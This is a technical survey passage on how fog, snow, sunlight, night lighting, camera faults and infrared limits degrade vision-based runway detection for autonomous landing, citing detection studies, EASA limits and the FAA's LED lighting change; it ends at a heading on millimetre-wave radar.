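Falling snow lowers contrast, as fog does, and flakes near the camera appear as bright specks in the image. Snow on the ground can cover the runway markings and the boundary between asphalt and grass, both of which the network may have relied on.

Ploughing exposes a dark strip whose edges may not match those of the runway. If crews clear only the middle 30 m of a runway 45 m wide, the strip looks like a complete runway with snow on both sides, and its apparent corners lie 7.5 m inside the surveyed ones. This shifts each corner by about 2 pixels when seen from 3 km away and about 24 pixels from 280 m. A network could reasonably mark the corners of the strip, but the pose solver will match them with the surveyed corners of the full runway.

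| Condition | Main change in the image | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Haze and fog | Contrast falls with distance | Covariate |
| Rain or snow in the air | A pale veil, with streaks or specks | Covariate |
| Wet runway | Darker asphalt, or reflections of the sky | Covariate |
| Low cloud | Part or all of the runway disappears | Covariate while the corners can still be located |
| Lying snow | Markings and edges disappear, or a new edge appears | Semantic |

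Engineers can prepare for the covariate shifts by altering existing images and keeping their labels. They first need a labelling rule for images where snow lies on the ground or where dense cloud or fog completely hides the runway. In these images, the correct label could be the surveyed runway corners or no answer.

### Landings in real and simulated weather

Real images of approaches in bad weather are scarce. Klushyn and colleagues report on one foggy approach to Charlotte. Fritsch and colleagues tested on 683 real images from 38 approaches, drawn from a collection with varied weather and times of day. That is too few approaches to establish accuracy separately for fog, rain and snow, because images from the same approach share the same weather.

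Simulators let researchers test complete landings. In *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner* (2024), Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues flew a simulated Boeing 747 to Toulouse in Microsoft Flight Simulator. Their system detected sharp changes in brightness across the image and fitted a line to the runway's axis of symmetry, without using a learned detector. A filter combined this line with other measurements, and its output steered the aircraft as an ILS signal would.

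On a sunny day, the lateral error had a standard deviation of about 0.1 m. The team then repeated one approach in six scenes, including overcast, cloudy and snowy ones. In the darker images, the lateral error rose to nearly 2 m far from the runway, and the aircraft took longer to line up with the runway. It still touched down within about 3 m of the centreline on a runway 45 m wide.

The result suggests that a filter can compensate for moderate losses in image quality. It provides little evidence about dense fog, however, because the team singled out brightness, which isn't the same as contrast. The simulation was also easier than a real landing. Whenever the image processing lost the runway, the simulator gave the autopilot the aircraft's true deviations, which would not be available in a landing without ILS or satellite signals.

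### Adding weather to the training images

Weather augmentation means altering training images to imitate bad weather while keeping their labels. For fog, the contrast law supplies the recipe. Over flat ground and with a level camera, a point that appears v − v₀ rows below the horizon lies at a distance of about

d = h · f / (v − v₀)

where h is the height of the camera above the ground and f is the focal length in pixels. The program computes exp(−3d/V) for each row, multiplies the clear image by it, and fills the remainder with the brightness of the fog. From 3 km out on a 3-degree path, the two ends of a 3 km runway lie about 51 and 26 rows below the horizon. At 5 km visibility, contrast has to fall from 17% to 2.7% within those 25 rows. An augmentation that mixes the same amount of grey into every row leaves the far corners much too clear. Real fog also forms layers and patches, which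 this formula ignores.

*YOLO-RWY* (2024) gives some evidence of what augmentation recovers. Its detector was trained on the rendered images from the first LARD, some of which were randomly altered during training by changing colour, geometry, sharpness and image quality and by adding artificial weather. The tests used LARD's real frames, split into an ordinary group and a harder one. Scores are mAP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds.

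| Detector | Ordinary real frames | Harder real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Standard small YOLO | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| The same with augmentation | 0.600 | 0.381 |
| Modified network, no augmentation | 0.600 | 0.393 |
| Modified network with augmentation | 0.611 | 0.413 |
| The same, tested on images 1,280 instead of 640 pixels wide | 0.744 | 0.517 |

Augmentation raised the score by between 0.01 and 0.03 on real frames and lowered it by 0.005 on the rendered test set with the standard network. The experiment applied all the changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the weather effects. Doubling the size of the test images helped far more, without retraining. Further training that included the ordinary real frames raised the score on the harder ones to about 0.58. For that detector, low resolution and a lack of real images evidently mattered more than a lack of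 artificial weather.

The rendered night images of Chigot and colleagues helped far more than this augmentation because they supplied the condition that the real training images lacked. But fog is less uniform than darkness with runway lights on, since its density can vary from one approach to the next and along a single line of sight.

Engineers can also add too much fog during augmentation. If the fog hides the runway corners but the labels stay the same, training rewards the network for guessing where the corners are, as it does with the cloud-covered flight images. Engineers can avoid this by changing the label to "no visible runway" when contrast falls below a set minimum.

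### Removing the weather from the camera image

The alternative is to leave the detector alone and clean its input. In principle, anyone who knows the fog's density and the distance to each point can solve the first equation of this section for the original brightness. With t = exp(−βd),

L₀ = (L − A · (1 − t)) / t

Dividing by t restores the contrast but multiplies the sensor's noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve. For a point 3 km away, the factor is about 6 at 5 km visibility and about 400 at 1.5 km. The cleaned image may still help a detector trained only in clear weather, because it looks more like the training images.

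A learned restoration network can go beyond this division, since it has seen many runways and can fill in what is missing. Information theory limits what this can achieve. If x is the camera image, g(x) the restored one and y the true corner positions, then

I(y; g(x)) ≤ I(y; x)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No processing of a foggy image can make it reveal more about where this particular runway lies. The restoration network does add general knowledge of what runways look like, but a detector trained on enough foggy images could acquire the same knowledge directly.

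The best-documented attempt to produce bad-weather landing images comes from Honeywell. For *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing*, Pal, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called AIRLAD from simulated approaches to Atlanta. It has 6,340 video frames each for rain, fog and snow, or about three and a half minutes per condition. The simulated images varied little within each condition, so the team trained an image generator to add variety. Its inputs are a text prompt, such as "An aircraft is landing in heavy fog", and an outline drawing or depth map meant to keep the runway in the same position.

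The team trained a network to turn bad-weather images into clear ones, using generated pairs of images that showed the same view with and without bad weather. In use, this network cleans each camera frame, another network rotates the frame until the runway is upright, and a YOLO detector looks for the centreline, the runway number and other markings.

The detection scores that Pal and colleagues published mainly measure the rotation step. The complete system reached an mAP50 of 0.99 on unrotated frames and 0.46 on frames rotated by 15 degrees. In the one comparison that concerns weather, they trained the cleaning network with and without an extra term that links it to the weather generator. The term raised mAP50 from 0.79 to 0.88 on frames rotated by 5 degrees, so better cleaning evidently helped that detector. But they report no scores by type of weather and none for a detector working on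 uncleaned images, so their results can't show how much of the loss the cleaning recovers, or whether training on bad-weather images would have worked as well.

The researchers did not test the cleaning on real weather either. They added artificial rain, fog and snow to one real photograph of an airport in Brazil and judged by eye that the runway kept its structure after cleaning.

Before Pal and colleagues adapted the weather generator to landing scenes, it put several false lines on the runway, light sources on the markings and buildings right beside the asphalt. Such errors spoil only training data when the generator is adding weather, but a network that made similar errors while removing weather in flight would give the detector false edges to measure. The risk is highest in dense fog, where the image constrains the result least. Since AIRLAD shows only one airport, in Atlanta, a network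 trained on it might also make a foggy runway elsewhere look like one there. The team also intends to show the cleaned image to the pilot, who could then see the same false details when checking the system by eye.

Cleaning can also do harm on clear days, because the network processes every frame. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) examines this side effect for object detection in general. A switch that turns cleaning off in clear air would need a reliable estimate of visibility and could still be set wrongly in thin haze.

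In *An Enhanced Aircraft Carrier Runway Detection Method Based on Image Dehazing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove haze before searching for the lines on a ship's deck. In *Multimodal sensor image enhancement for runway detection under low visibility*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use an infrared image to improve the visible one and report better detection. The second approach avoids the limit above because another sensor can supply information that the visible image has lost.

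Cleaning images in software also complicates the checks that a landing system runs during the approach. A good restoration network makes a foggy frame resemble the clear training images, even if the runway appears in the wrong place. A runtime monitor that examined only the cleaned frame could then accept it as familiar, so it would also have to examine the original camera image, where the fog is still visible.

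## How sunlight, shadow and night change the image

The time of day changes how much light there is and where it comes from. After dark, most of it comes from lamps. The camera records this light in a limited range of pixel values, so a runway edge can disappear from the image even in clear air.

### From brightness to pixel value

During an exposure, each pixel on the sensor collects electrons in proportion to the light that reaches it. The camera multiplies this count by a gain and rounds the result to a step on a fixed scale, which runs from 0 to 255 in an 8-bit image:

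N = k · L · t

pixel value = min(255, g · N)

Here L is the brightness of the surface, t the exposure time, g the gain, and k a constant that depends on the lens and sensor. A surface bright enough to reach the limit is saturated, and any two saturated surfaces look identical in the image, however much their brightness differs.

Noise limits how dark a detail the camera can record. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N electrons varies by about √N between exposures. Reading out the sensor adds an error r, which brings the total noise to √(N + r²).

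Dynamic range is the ratio between the largest and smallest signals that a camera can record in one image. *Photometry of Fireballs using High Frame Rate Cameras* (2026), a study of meteors, describes a camera whose pixels each hold up to 3,162 electrons at high gain, with a read-out error of about 21.8 electrons. This gives a dynamic range of about 145 to 1. A real scene can span 100,000,000 to 1, according to *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026).

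Cameras automatically adjust exposure time and gain to suit the light. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) explains that a longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. If an aircraft's nose swings sideways at 2 degrees per second, a LARD 2.0 image shifts by 0.3 pixels in 10 milliseconds and by 3 pixels in 100 milliseconds. At 6 km, 3 pixels is almost half the width of the runway. Raising the gain instead avoids this blur, but it amplifies noise along with the signal, and each pixel reaches its maximum value with fewer electrons.

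A distant runway fills too little of the image to influence the camera's exposure settings, so a controller that averages the whole image sets the exposure for the sky and the fields.

### How low sun removes an edge

Suppose an aircraft lands towards a low sun, and the far end of the runway lies in the sun's reflection. With invented brightness values, and a camera that records one step per unit of brightness at its normal exposure, the pixel values are:

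| Surface | Brightness | Normal exposure | One-eighth exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, near end | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| Grass, near end | 90 | 90 | 11 |
| Asphalt, far end | 1,200 | 255 | 150 |
| Grass, far end | 800 | 255 | 100 |

At the normal exposure, the near edge of the runway has a contrast of 30 brightness steps, but the far edge is invisible, and no later processing can recover it from this image. The shorter exposure gives the far edge a contrast of 50 steps but leaves only 3 at the near edge, where noise can hide them. Neither exposure therefore gives the second stage four clear corners.

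One remedy is to merge several images with different exposures. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) rejects this for cars because the processing takes too long. On an aircraft, the view also moves between exposures. The block-wise method takes a single image but computes a separate exposure time for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. A distant runway can fit into one block, and both ends would then share an exposure.

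The driving study uses a modulo sensor, whose pixels restart from zero when they reach their limit. In the example above, the far asphalt would have a value of 176 and the far grass 32, so the edge between them would remain. In the study, YOLO detectors did better on such images than on ordinary ones under extreme saturation, without retraining. The restarts also create false edges wherever brightness changes gradually, which could matter more for a runway detector that depends on a few straight lines.

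### Glare and backlighting

When the sun is in the frame or just outside it, the lens and any windscreen in front scatter sunlight across the image as glare. A level camera with LARD 2.0's 60-degree field of view has the sun in the frame when the aircraft flies towards it and the sun is less than 30 degrees above the horizon. Glare reduces the contrast of edges and markings, as haze does, but the loss depends on how close a point is to the sun in the image, so the left edge of a runway can fade while the right edge stays clear. Reflections between the lens surfaces can also add bright spots that resemble lamps.

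Backlighting changes the relative brightness of paint, asphalt and grass. Flat surfaces reflect light from a low sun towards an aircraft flying in the sun's direction. When the sun is 3 degrees above the horizon, its mirror image lies 3 degrees below, where the touchdown point appears on a 3-degree approach. Worn or damp asphalt can then look brighter than the grass, and white paint may no longer stand out from the asphalt. A detector that has learned to recognise a runway as a dark strip with white marks would then have neither cue.

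This alignment doesn't last long. At 45 degrees latitude around the equinox, the sun climbs about 10 degrees an hour after sunrise, so its reflection crosses a 3 km runway, seen from 3 km out, in about 10 minutes. Rough asphalt spreads the reflection and prolongs the effect. A test set with randomly chosen times of day would still contain few such images, but an airline with a daily early-morning arrival might encounter these conditions for weeks.

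### Shadows

Shadows change where edges appear to be. An object of height H casts a shadow H / tan(e) long when the sun is at elevation e, so a 20 m building casts a shadow about 230 m long at 5 degrees. A shadow edge that crosses the runway near the threshold can look like the end of the pavement. The longest shadows are fainter, because a very low sun adds little light to flat ground.

Many training images are made from satellite photographs, and their shadows stay the same whatever time is set in the LARD 2.0 scenario file. Most high-resolution imaging satellites pass overhead in mid-morning, so the shadows are usually mid-morning ones. Fritsch and colleagues add artificial shadows to their training images and vary the colour and contrast, but don't measure how much each change helps.

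The aircraft's own shadow can also enter the image. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) traced errors in TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for taxiing, to this shadow. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway centreline, and a controller steers by these estimates.

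The team simulated more than 4,000 runs between 6 am and 6 pm in varied weather. The aircraft started up to 8 m off the centreline and had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of it and stay there. It succeeded in 55% of the runs and left the runway in 9%. It failed consistently in the dim early morning, but it also performed erratically on clear afternoons, when the images were bright.

Shortly after noon, the aircraft's shadow entered the frame and moved across it. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimates. The controller succeeded every time, so the network had caused the failures.

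Retraining on images from the full range of times, weather and positions raised the success rate to 82% and made performance consistent across the day. The new training set was no larger than the old one, so the gain came from the greater variety of images. An 18% failure rate is still far too high for an aircraft. The test conditions also came from the same range as the new training images, so the result doesn't measure performance outside that range.

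### Season and dusk

The contrast between a runway and the ground beside it changes as the ground changes colour with the seasons. Green grass stands out clearly from dark asphalt, but dry grass can look much like old concrete. The painted markings stay the same, so a network that relies on them should lose less accuracy than one that relies on the pavement edge. A satellite photograph records only one season and one set of shadows, so a dataset with one photograph per airport can't show how the same runway changes over a year.

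At dusk, the difference in brightness between paint and pavement can fall below the camera's noise. Daylight falls by a factor of about 100 in the half hour after sunset. Suppose the meteor camera collects 2,000 electrons per pixel from paint and 800 from asphalt just before sunset. The difference of 1,200 is 24 times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 20 and 8, and the difference of 12 is smaller than the noise of 22. Making the exposure ten times longer raises the difference to 120 and the noise to only 26, but it also increases the motion blur described above.

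Airports also switch on the runway lights around this time, so for a while the image contains both faint markings and bright lamps. A training set with only noon and midnight scenes would lack this combination.

### Why night is more than a darker day

At night the paint and the pavement edge largely disappear from the image, and lamps mark the runway instead. FAA's *Chapter 2. Aeronautical Lighting and Other Airport Visual Aids*, from the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, describes the patterns:

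| Lights | What a landing aircraft faces | Nearest daytime cue |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | A pattern reaching 730 to 910 m out from the threshold on precision runways | None |
| Threshold | Green lights | Threshold stripes |
| Edge | White lights, turning yellow over the last 600 m or half the runway, whichever is less, on instrument runways | Pavement edge |
| Centreline | Lights every 15 m, white at first and red over the last 300 m | Painted centreline |
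| Touchdown zone | Two rows of white light bars over up to the first 900 m | Touchdown markings |
| Runway end | Red lights | Far edge of the pavement |

Only some precision runways have centreline and touchdown-zone lights, so two runways with the same markings can look different after dark. Controllers can change the brightness of the lights, sometimes at a pilot's request. At some airports, pilots turn the lights on by radio, and they stay on for 15 minutes.

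International standards allow runway edge lamps to stand up to 3 m outside the runway edge, so a network that placed the edge at the lamps could misplace a corner by as much as 9.5 pixels at 280 m. The standards also allow the lamps to be up to 60 m apart. In a LARD 2.0 image, lamps with that spacing are about half a pixel apart at 6 km, where they merge into a line. They appear as separate dots at 1 km, where they are 3 pixels apart, and at 280 m, where they are 17 pixels apart.

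At night, an exposure long enough to show the pavement saturates the runway lights, so they appear as white blobs without the colours that distinguish the threshold from the far end. A detector trained on daytime images could also include the approach lights in its bounding box, which would place the near end of the runway hundreds of metres short of its true position.

Dimming alone would be a covariate shift. The runway lamps add a semantic shift because they replace the markings in the image, although the correct corners are still those of the pavement. Darkening a daytime image does not add lamps, so artificial brightness tests and proofs that cover only uniform changes in brightness miss much of what changes at night.

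### Detectors at night

LARD 2.0 and the operational design domain (ODD) of Dario and colleagues both exclude night. The clearest evidence on night images still comes from Chigot and colleagues. A detector trained on real daytime images lost accuracy after dark, and training with rendered night scenes recovered much of it. In the night image they chose as representative, the daytime-trained detector drew no box, while every detector trained with rendered night scenes found the runway.

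Adding night scenes to the training data did not always reduce accuracy on daytime images. When the team replaced half of the rendered daytime images with night ones, the score on real daytime images fell from 0.590 to 0.576 for the detector trained only on renderings, but rose from 0.653 to 0.668 for the one trained on real and rendered images together.

Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained on rendered *daytime* images. Those images cover far more airports than the real set, so some of the improvement at night may come from the wider range of airports.

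Fritsch and colleagues include night approaches among their real images but say that night images are underrepresented in the training data. They show one night image in which their network found every visible runway line, but they don't report a separate score for night. Detecting lines may work well on a lit runway, because rows of lamps trace the edges even when no lamp stands exactly at a corner.

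*Real-Time Runway Detection Using Dual-Modal Fusion of Visible and Infrared Data* (2025) combines images from an ordinary camera and an infrared one, which records runway lights and surfaces differently. It introduces RDD5000, a set of 5,000 pairs of real images, and a network that marks the runway's pixels instead of drawing a box. The network processes the two images separately in its first two stages, where colour and texture differ most, and with shared layers in the next three. It tolerates pairs that don't line up and handles 155 images per second on one graphics processor.

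On the same dataset, the network in *Joint airport runway segmentation and line detection via multi-task learning* (2025) reached an IoU of 0.971 for the runway area and 0.626 for the edge lines. Its area scores stayed between 0.951 and 0.966 across different airports and difficult conditions, including night and smog. These area scores aren't comparable with the much lower night scores of Chigot and colleagues, which are average precisions. The low line score suggests that a good fit to the area doesn't guarantee accurate edges, which the position estimate needs.

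### TaxiNet from day to evening

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) tested whether a separate detector could warn that a vision-based controller was about to fail as night fell. The controller was a version of TaxiNet trained only on simulated images from 8 am to noon. When they ran it between 5 pm and 10 pm, the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 pm.

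The shift detector is a small network trained to pick the more recent image from a shuffled pair. If conditions haven't changed, it can do no better than chance. For each new taxi run, it compares one image from that run with a randomly chosen earlier image held back from training. The new image then joins the training data and the network trains a little further, which takes less than two seconds on a laptop.

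A running score turns these comparisons into an alarm. After n comparisons with S correct answers, the score is

M = e^S / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

Each correct answer multiplies the score by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. If both are equally likely, the average factor is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Statisticians call such a process a martingale, and under a theorem by Joseph Doob, its probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. The detector raises an alert when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct answers.

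The team simulated 1,000 taxi runs in X-Plane 11 and took one random image from each. The 639 runs from before 5 pm served as the earlier data, and the 361 evening runs followed in chronological order. The simulator steered every run by the aircraft's true position, so the detector could not just react to an aircraft that had already left the runway. For comparison, the team tested an older method that measures how far each new image is from earlier ones, using either the raw images or features from a pretrained network.

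| Method | Mean evening runs before an alert | Mean alert time | Shifts missed in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the newer image | 14 | 5:12 pm | 0 | 2 |
| Distance between learned features | 37 | 5:30 pm | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between raw images | 161 | 7:25 pm | 34 | 2 |

On average, the new detector raised an alert 68 minutes before the failures began, while the images still looked much like those from the afternoon. The slowest method raised its alert an average of 65 minutes after the failures began. There were two false alarms in 300 trials, a rate of 0.67%, within the promised 1%.

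An alert shows that the images have changed but doesn't by itself show that the controller is about to fail. TaxiNet could still steer at 5:12 pm. The lead time also depends on traffic. The simulation had a taxi run about every 50 seconds. With one run every 10 minutes from 5 pm, 13 correct answers would take until about 7 pm, well after the failures began. Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes across many runs, not for stopping an aircraft during a run.

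The experiment is old and covers taxiing, where the runway fills much of the image. On an approach, a network that compares whole images could detect nightfall from the sky and surrounding lights without detecting changes in the distant runway.

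## How cameras, infrared sensors and radar degrade

The images from an aircraft's camera can change slowly over months, even on the same approach in the same clear weather, because insects collect on the window, the mount shifts slightly, and some pixels stop working. Infrared cameras and radar can show a runway in some conditions that hide it from an ordinary camera, but they have their own weaknesses.

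### A simple model of a degraded image

Most camera faults fit into one equation. If S is the brightness of the scene in the direction of each pixel, the camera records

I = g · [ T · (K ∗ S) + (1 − T) · B ] + n

K is a blur, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its surroundings. T is the share of light that gets past any obstruction, from 0 (blocked) to 1 (clear), and B is the brightness of the obstruction. g is the camera's gain, which multiplies the result, and n is noise.

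| Fault | Terms it changes | Effect on the image | Usual onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | K | Softens every edge | Sudden after a knock, slow with wear |
| Vibration | K | Smears edges differently in each frame | Varies with engine speed and turbulence |
| Motion blur | K | Smears edges along the direction of motion | Varies with exposure time |
| Water droplets | K and T, in patches | Bends and smears the scene behind them | Sudden |
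| Ice | K and T, in a growing patch | Blurs the scene, then hides it | Minutes |
| Insects | T, in patches | Soft dark spots | Sudden, then accumulating |
| Scratches | T and B | Bright haze when the sun strikes them | Slow |
| Dead pixels | T and B, at single pixels | Fixed dark or bright points | Sudden or slow |
| Sensor noise | n | Grain, worst in dark areas | Grows with heat and age |
| Compression | n, depending on the scene | Lost detail and false block edges | Varies with the data link |

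Blur hides a runway's markings long before it hides the runway. Threshold stripes are about 1.8 m wide with similar gaps, so at 1 km a stripe and a gap together cover about 3 pixels of a LARD 2.0 image. A uniform blur 3 pixels wide turns them into an even grey. The same blur only softens the edges of the runway, which is 40 pixels wide at that distance.

An insect's effect on the image depends on where it sits. Suppose it leaves a dark spot 3 mm across on a window 100 mm in front of a lens with a 5 mm opening. The spot blocks at most 9/25, or 36%, of the light from any one direction, because the rest passes around it into the lens. Its shadow is about 8/100 of a radian wide, or 71 pixels, which covers the whole runway at 3 km. A difference of 100 brightness steps between paint and asphalt would fall to 64 at the centre of the shadow. With a 2 mm opening, the same spot would black out the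 centre completely. If the spot were on the lens itself, it would dim the whole picture without leaving a distinct shadow.

The most detailed limits on such faults come from the rules for enhanced flight vision systems (EFVS). These show a sensor image of the scene ahead on a transparent display in front of the pilot, who may use it to descend below the decision height before the runway is visible to the naked eye. EASA sets these limits, among others:

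| Property | Limit | Equivalent in a LARD 2.0 image or in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 1% of the display, no cluster above 0.02% | A cluster of 210 pixels, if applied to the whole image |
| Shaking of the image | 0.6 milliradians | Half a pixel |
| Optical distortion | 5% in the central field | 15 pixels at a point 300 pixels from the centre |
| Delay | 100 milliseconds | 7 m of flight at 70 m/s |

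These limits assume a human viewer. A cluster of 210 dead pixels covers almost twice as much of the image as the runway does at 6 km. A pilot would recognise a fixed spot on the display and wait for the runway to grow beyond it, but a detector that processes each frame separately could miss the runway or draw a box around the part still visible. A delay of 100 milliseconds hardly bothers a pilot, but a landing system that ignored it would compute a position 7 m behind the aircraft. Distortion does little harm if engineers have measured it and the pose solver corrects for it.

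### Sudden faults and slow ageing

A droplet, an insect strike or a failed connector changes the image from one frame to the next, so comparing consecutive frames can reveal it. A frozen image is harder to recognise because every frame is a good picture of the runway. If the picture freezes 3 km from the threshold, the computed position is 140 m out of date after two seconds. EASA lists frozen and offset images among the faults that could give pilots hazardously misleading information. An EFVS must warn the crew when it detects a frozen image and remove misleading parts of the display after any malfunction it detects.

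Ageing changes images gradually, without such a jump, as grit scours the window, the sensor becomes noisier and the mount settles. If contrast fell by 0.1% per flight, the difference between consecutive flights would not be noticeable, but only 61% of the original contrast would remain after 500 flights. Comparing new images with older ones, as Luo and colleagues did for nightfall, could reveal this decline, but only if the older images date from before it.

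Slow ageing can also reduce the safety margin that engineers measured on a new camera. A system that easily detects the runway through thin haze in its first month may fail to detect it in the same haze two years later. A test set of images from clean, new cameras can't show this combined effect of ageing and haze.

### A camera turned by half a degree

A knock or a badly fitted bracket can leave a camera pointing slightly to one side. If the LARD 2.0 camera, with its focal length of 887 pixels, turns by 0.5 degrees, everything near the centre of the image moves sideways by

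887 × tan 0.5° ≈ 8 pixels

The resulting position error depends on where the system gets its orientation. Suppose inertial sensors supply the aircraft's attitude, and the software assumes that the camera still points straight ahead. The pose solver can then account for the shift only by moving the aircraft sideways. At 3 km, the error is

3,000 × tan 0.5° ≈ 26 m

which is more than half the width of a 45 m runway. It shrinks in proportion to the distance and is about 2.4 m at 280 m.

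The 26 m figure is calculated from the near end of the runway. The far end of a 3 km runway is 6 km away, where the same turn corresponds to 52 m. No sideways movement fits both ends, so a solver that weights all four corners equally estimates about 31 m, with errors of about 1.5 pixels at the near corners and 3 pixels at the far ones.

If the system instead solves for the full pose from the image, the turn mostly causes an attitude error. A camera turned 0.5 degrees about its own lens takes the same picture as a correctly aligned camera in the same position on an aircraft whose heading differs by 0.5 degrees. The solver therefore finds the correct camera position but gets the aircraft's heading wrong by 0.5 degrees. The corners fit as well as before, so a geometric check of the fit does not reveal the turn. The system also uses the aircraft's attitude to convert the camera's position into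 that of the aircraft's reference point, which adds a position error of 0.17 m if the camera is 20 m ahead of that point.

Inertial attitude lets the solver work with fewer corners, but it also turns any error in the camera's mounting angle into a position error.

A turned camera still produces a sharp, well-exposed image of the complete runway, but the runway appears 8 pixels to one side of where it should be. Many training images look the same, because an aircraft's heading varies by more than half a degree during ordinary approaches. A runtime monitor that compares images with the training data would therefore have no basis for rejecting this one.

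EASA limits the displacement between the image from an enhanced flight vision system (EFVS) and the real scene to 5 milliradians (0.29 degrees) at the centre of the display, which is 3 m to the side at a range of 2,000 ft (610 m). EASA's guidance lists misalignment of the installed sensor as one of the main causes. The rules for approach-only systems are based on the pilot switching to natural vision for the last 30 m of descent, and so seeing the real runway instead of the displaced image. There is no such switch in a system that steers by the computed position all the way to touchdown.

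### Infrared cameras in fog and rain

Infrared cameras record radiation with longer wavelengths than visible light. Landing systems use three bands, and an aircraft may carry sensors for more than one:

| Band | Wavelength | Main source in a runway scene |
|---|---|---|
| Short-wave | About 1 to 2 µm | Hot lamp filaments, reflected sunlight |
| Mid-wave | 3 to 5 µm | Hot objects, some heat from the ground |
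| Long-wave | 8 to 14 µm | Heat from the ground |

A thermal camera shows the runway only if the pavement and the ground beside it appear to differ in temperature. If ΔT is the difference at the ground and τ is the share of the radiation the air lets through, the camera receives a difference of τ · ΔT. This difference has to exceed the smallest one the sensor can distinguish from its own noise.

Corné and Helander Sjöblom (2019), in *Investigation of IR transmittance in different weather conditions*, a master's thesis at the aircraft maker Saab, used this condition to estimate how far such a camera can see in fog. They assumed a difference of 2 K at the ground and sensor limits of 0.018 K for mid-wave and 0.020 K for long-wave, so about 1% of the radiation has to reach the camera. An atmospheric simulation then gave these ranges:

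| Visibility | Radiation fog, mid-wave | Radiation fog, long-wave | Advection fog, mid-wave | Advection fog, long-wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 m | 500 m | 2,100 m | 590 m | 580 m |
| 350 m | 330 m | 1,300 m | 380 m | 370 m |
| 200 m | 170 m | 780 m | 220 m | 210 m |
| 50 m | 38 m | 190 m | 55 m | 54 m |

Radiation fog forms when the ground cools on a clear night. Most of its droplets are small enough to scatter little long-wave infrared. Advection fog forms when moist air, often from the sea, drifts over a colder surface. Its droplets vary more in size, and the larger ones scatter infrared about as strongly as visible light. Flying's *How it Works*, a magazine explainer, favors mid-wave sensors in thick marine fog, but their simulated advantage there is only 10 m.

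A visibility limit is therefore a poor way to define the operational design domain (ODD) of an infrared system. At a visibility of 550 m, a long-wave camera might detect the runway from 2,100 m or from 580 m, depending on droplet properties that airports don't report.

The ranges are also optimistic for a learned detector because they are the distances at which the temperature difference equals the sensor's noise. If a network needs a difference five times as large, the long-wave range in radiation fog at 550 m visibility falls from 2,100 m to about 1,300 m.

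Rain removes most of the advantage, because raindrops are much larger than any of these wavelengths and scatter all of them about equally. In Corné and Helander Sjöblom's simulation, the range was about 750 m in light rain and 1,600 m in heavy rain. The range was longer in heavy rain because the simulated light rain falls from a cloud that reaches almost to the ground, whereas the heavy rain falls from a higher one. When the two students simulated light rain with the higher cloud, far more radiation reached the camera. The height of the cloud base may therefore matter more on a rainy approach than the rate of rainfall.

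### Equal temperatures and cold lamps

Even in clear air, a runway can fade from a thermal image because asphalt and grass warm and cool at different rates, and at certain times of day their temperatures cross. Wind, rain and thick cloud also reduce the temperature difference. In the example above, a difference of 0.2 K instead of 2 K would require 10% of the radiation to reach the camera, which roughly halves the range. After the temperatures cross, a runway that had looked brighter than the grass looks darker. If a detector was trained only on afternoon images, its training data may contain no examples of this reversal.

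Simulating these differences for training is difficult. Corné and Helander Sjöblom computed the temperature of each surface from sunshine, air temperature, wind and heat flow in the ground. The computed temperatures were consistently lower than those they measured with a thermal camera outside their office, so they had to add a correction for each surface and type of weather. An error of 1 K would be half of the temperature difference that the runway detection depends on.

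A thermal camera needs recalibration during use because its pixels gradually start to respond differently to the same heat. The picture may be unusable during calibration, so EASA wants any calibration longer than 100 milliseconds to wait for a less critical phase of flight, unless the pilot orders it. Direct sunlight can also leave a lasting mark on the sensor, which calibration has to remove.

Infrared sensors used to detect approach lights easily because the hot filament in an incandescent lamp emits strongly at 1 to 2 µm. According to FlightGlobal, manufacturers extended their mid-wave sensors to shorter wavelengths or added a short-wave sensor to record this emission. LEDs have no hot filament and emit hardly any infrared. The FAA's *InFO 11004* (2011), a notice to aircraft operators, warned that they are much less visible through an enhanced flight vision system (EFVS). Infrared was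 still the most common EFVS sensor when the FAA's *EFVS Quarterly* (2022) cautioned that crews might have to go around if they can't identify the lights.

Airports are replacing incandescent lamps with LEDs because manufacturers make fewer incandescent bulbs. The FAA ordered the change for approach lights in March 2024, according to AIN's *Universal's ClearVision Adapts to Airport Lighting Changes* (2024). NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, describes LED lighting as essentially invisible to most EFVS. Carey reports in *LED Switch Could Make Vision Credit ‘Irrelevant’* that the FAA thinks pilots with older systems may lose the operational benefit of having one.

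For a learned detector that relies on lamps in infrared images, this is a semantic shift. The lamps disappear from the image even though the camera, air and pavement haven't changed. Airports convert at different times, and in 2022 FAA offices were still working out how to track which ones had converted. An operator would need that information to exclude the converted runways from the ODD.

Manufacturers have responded by adding sensors. The system described in Flying has a visible-light sensor for LEDs and blends its image with the infrared image. Universal Avionics told AIN that its newer camera combines thermal imaging with five other sensors. A visible-light sensor can detect the lamps only as far as visible light penetrates the fog, so it doesn't fully replace the infrared signal that hot filaments used to provide.

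### Millimetre-wave radar

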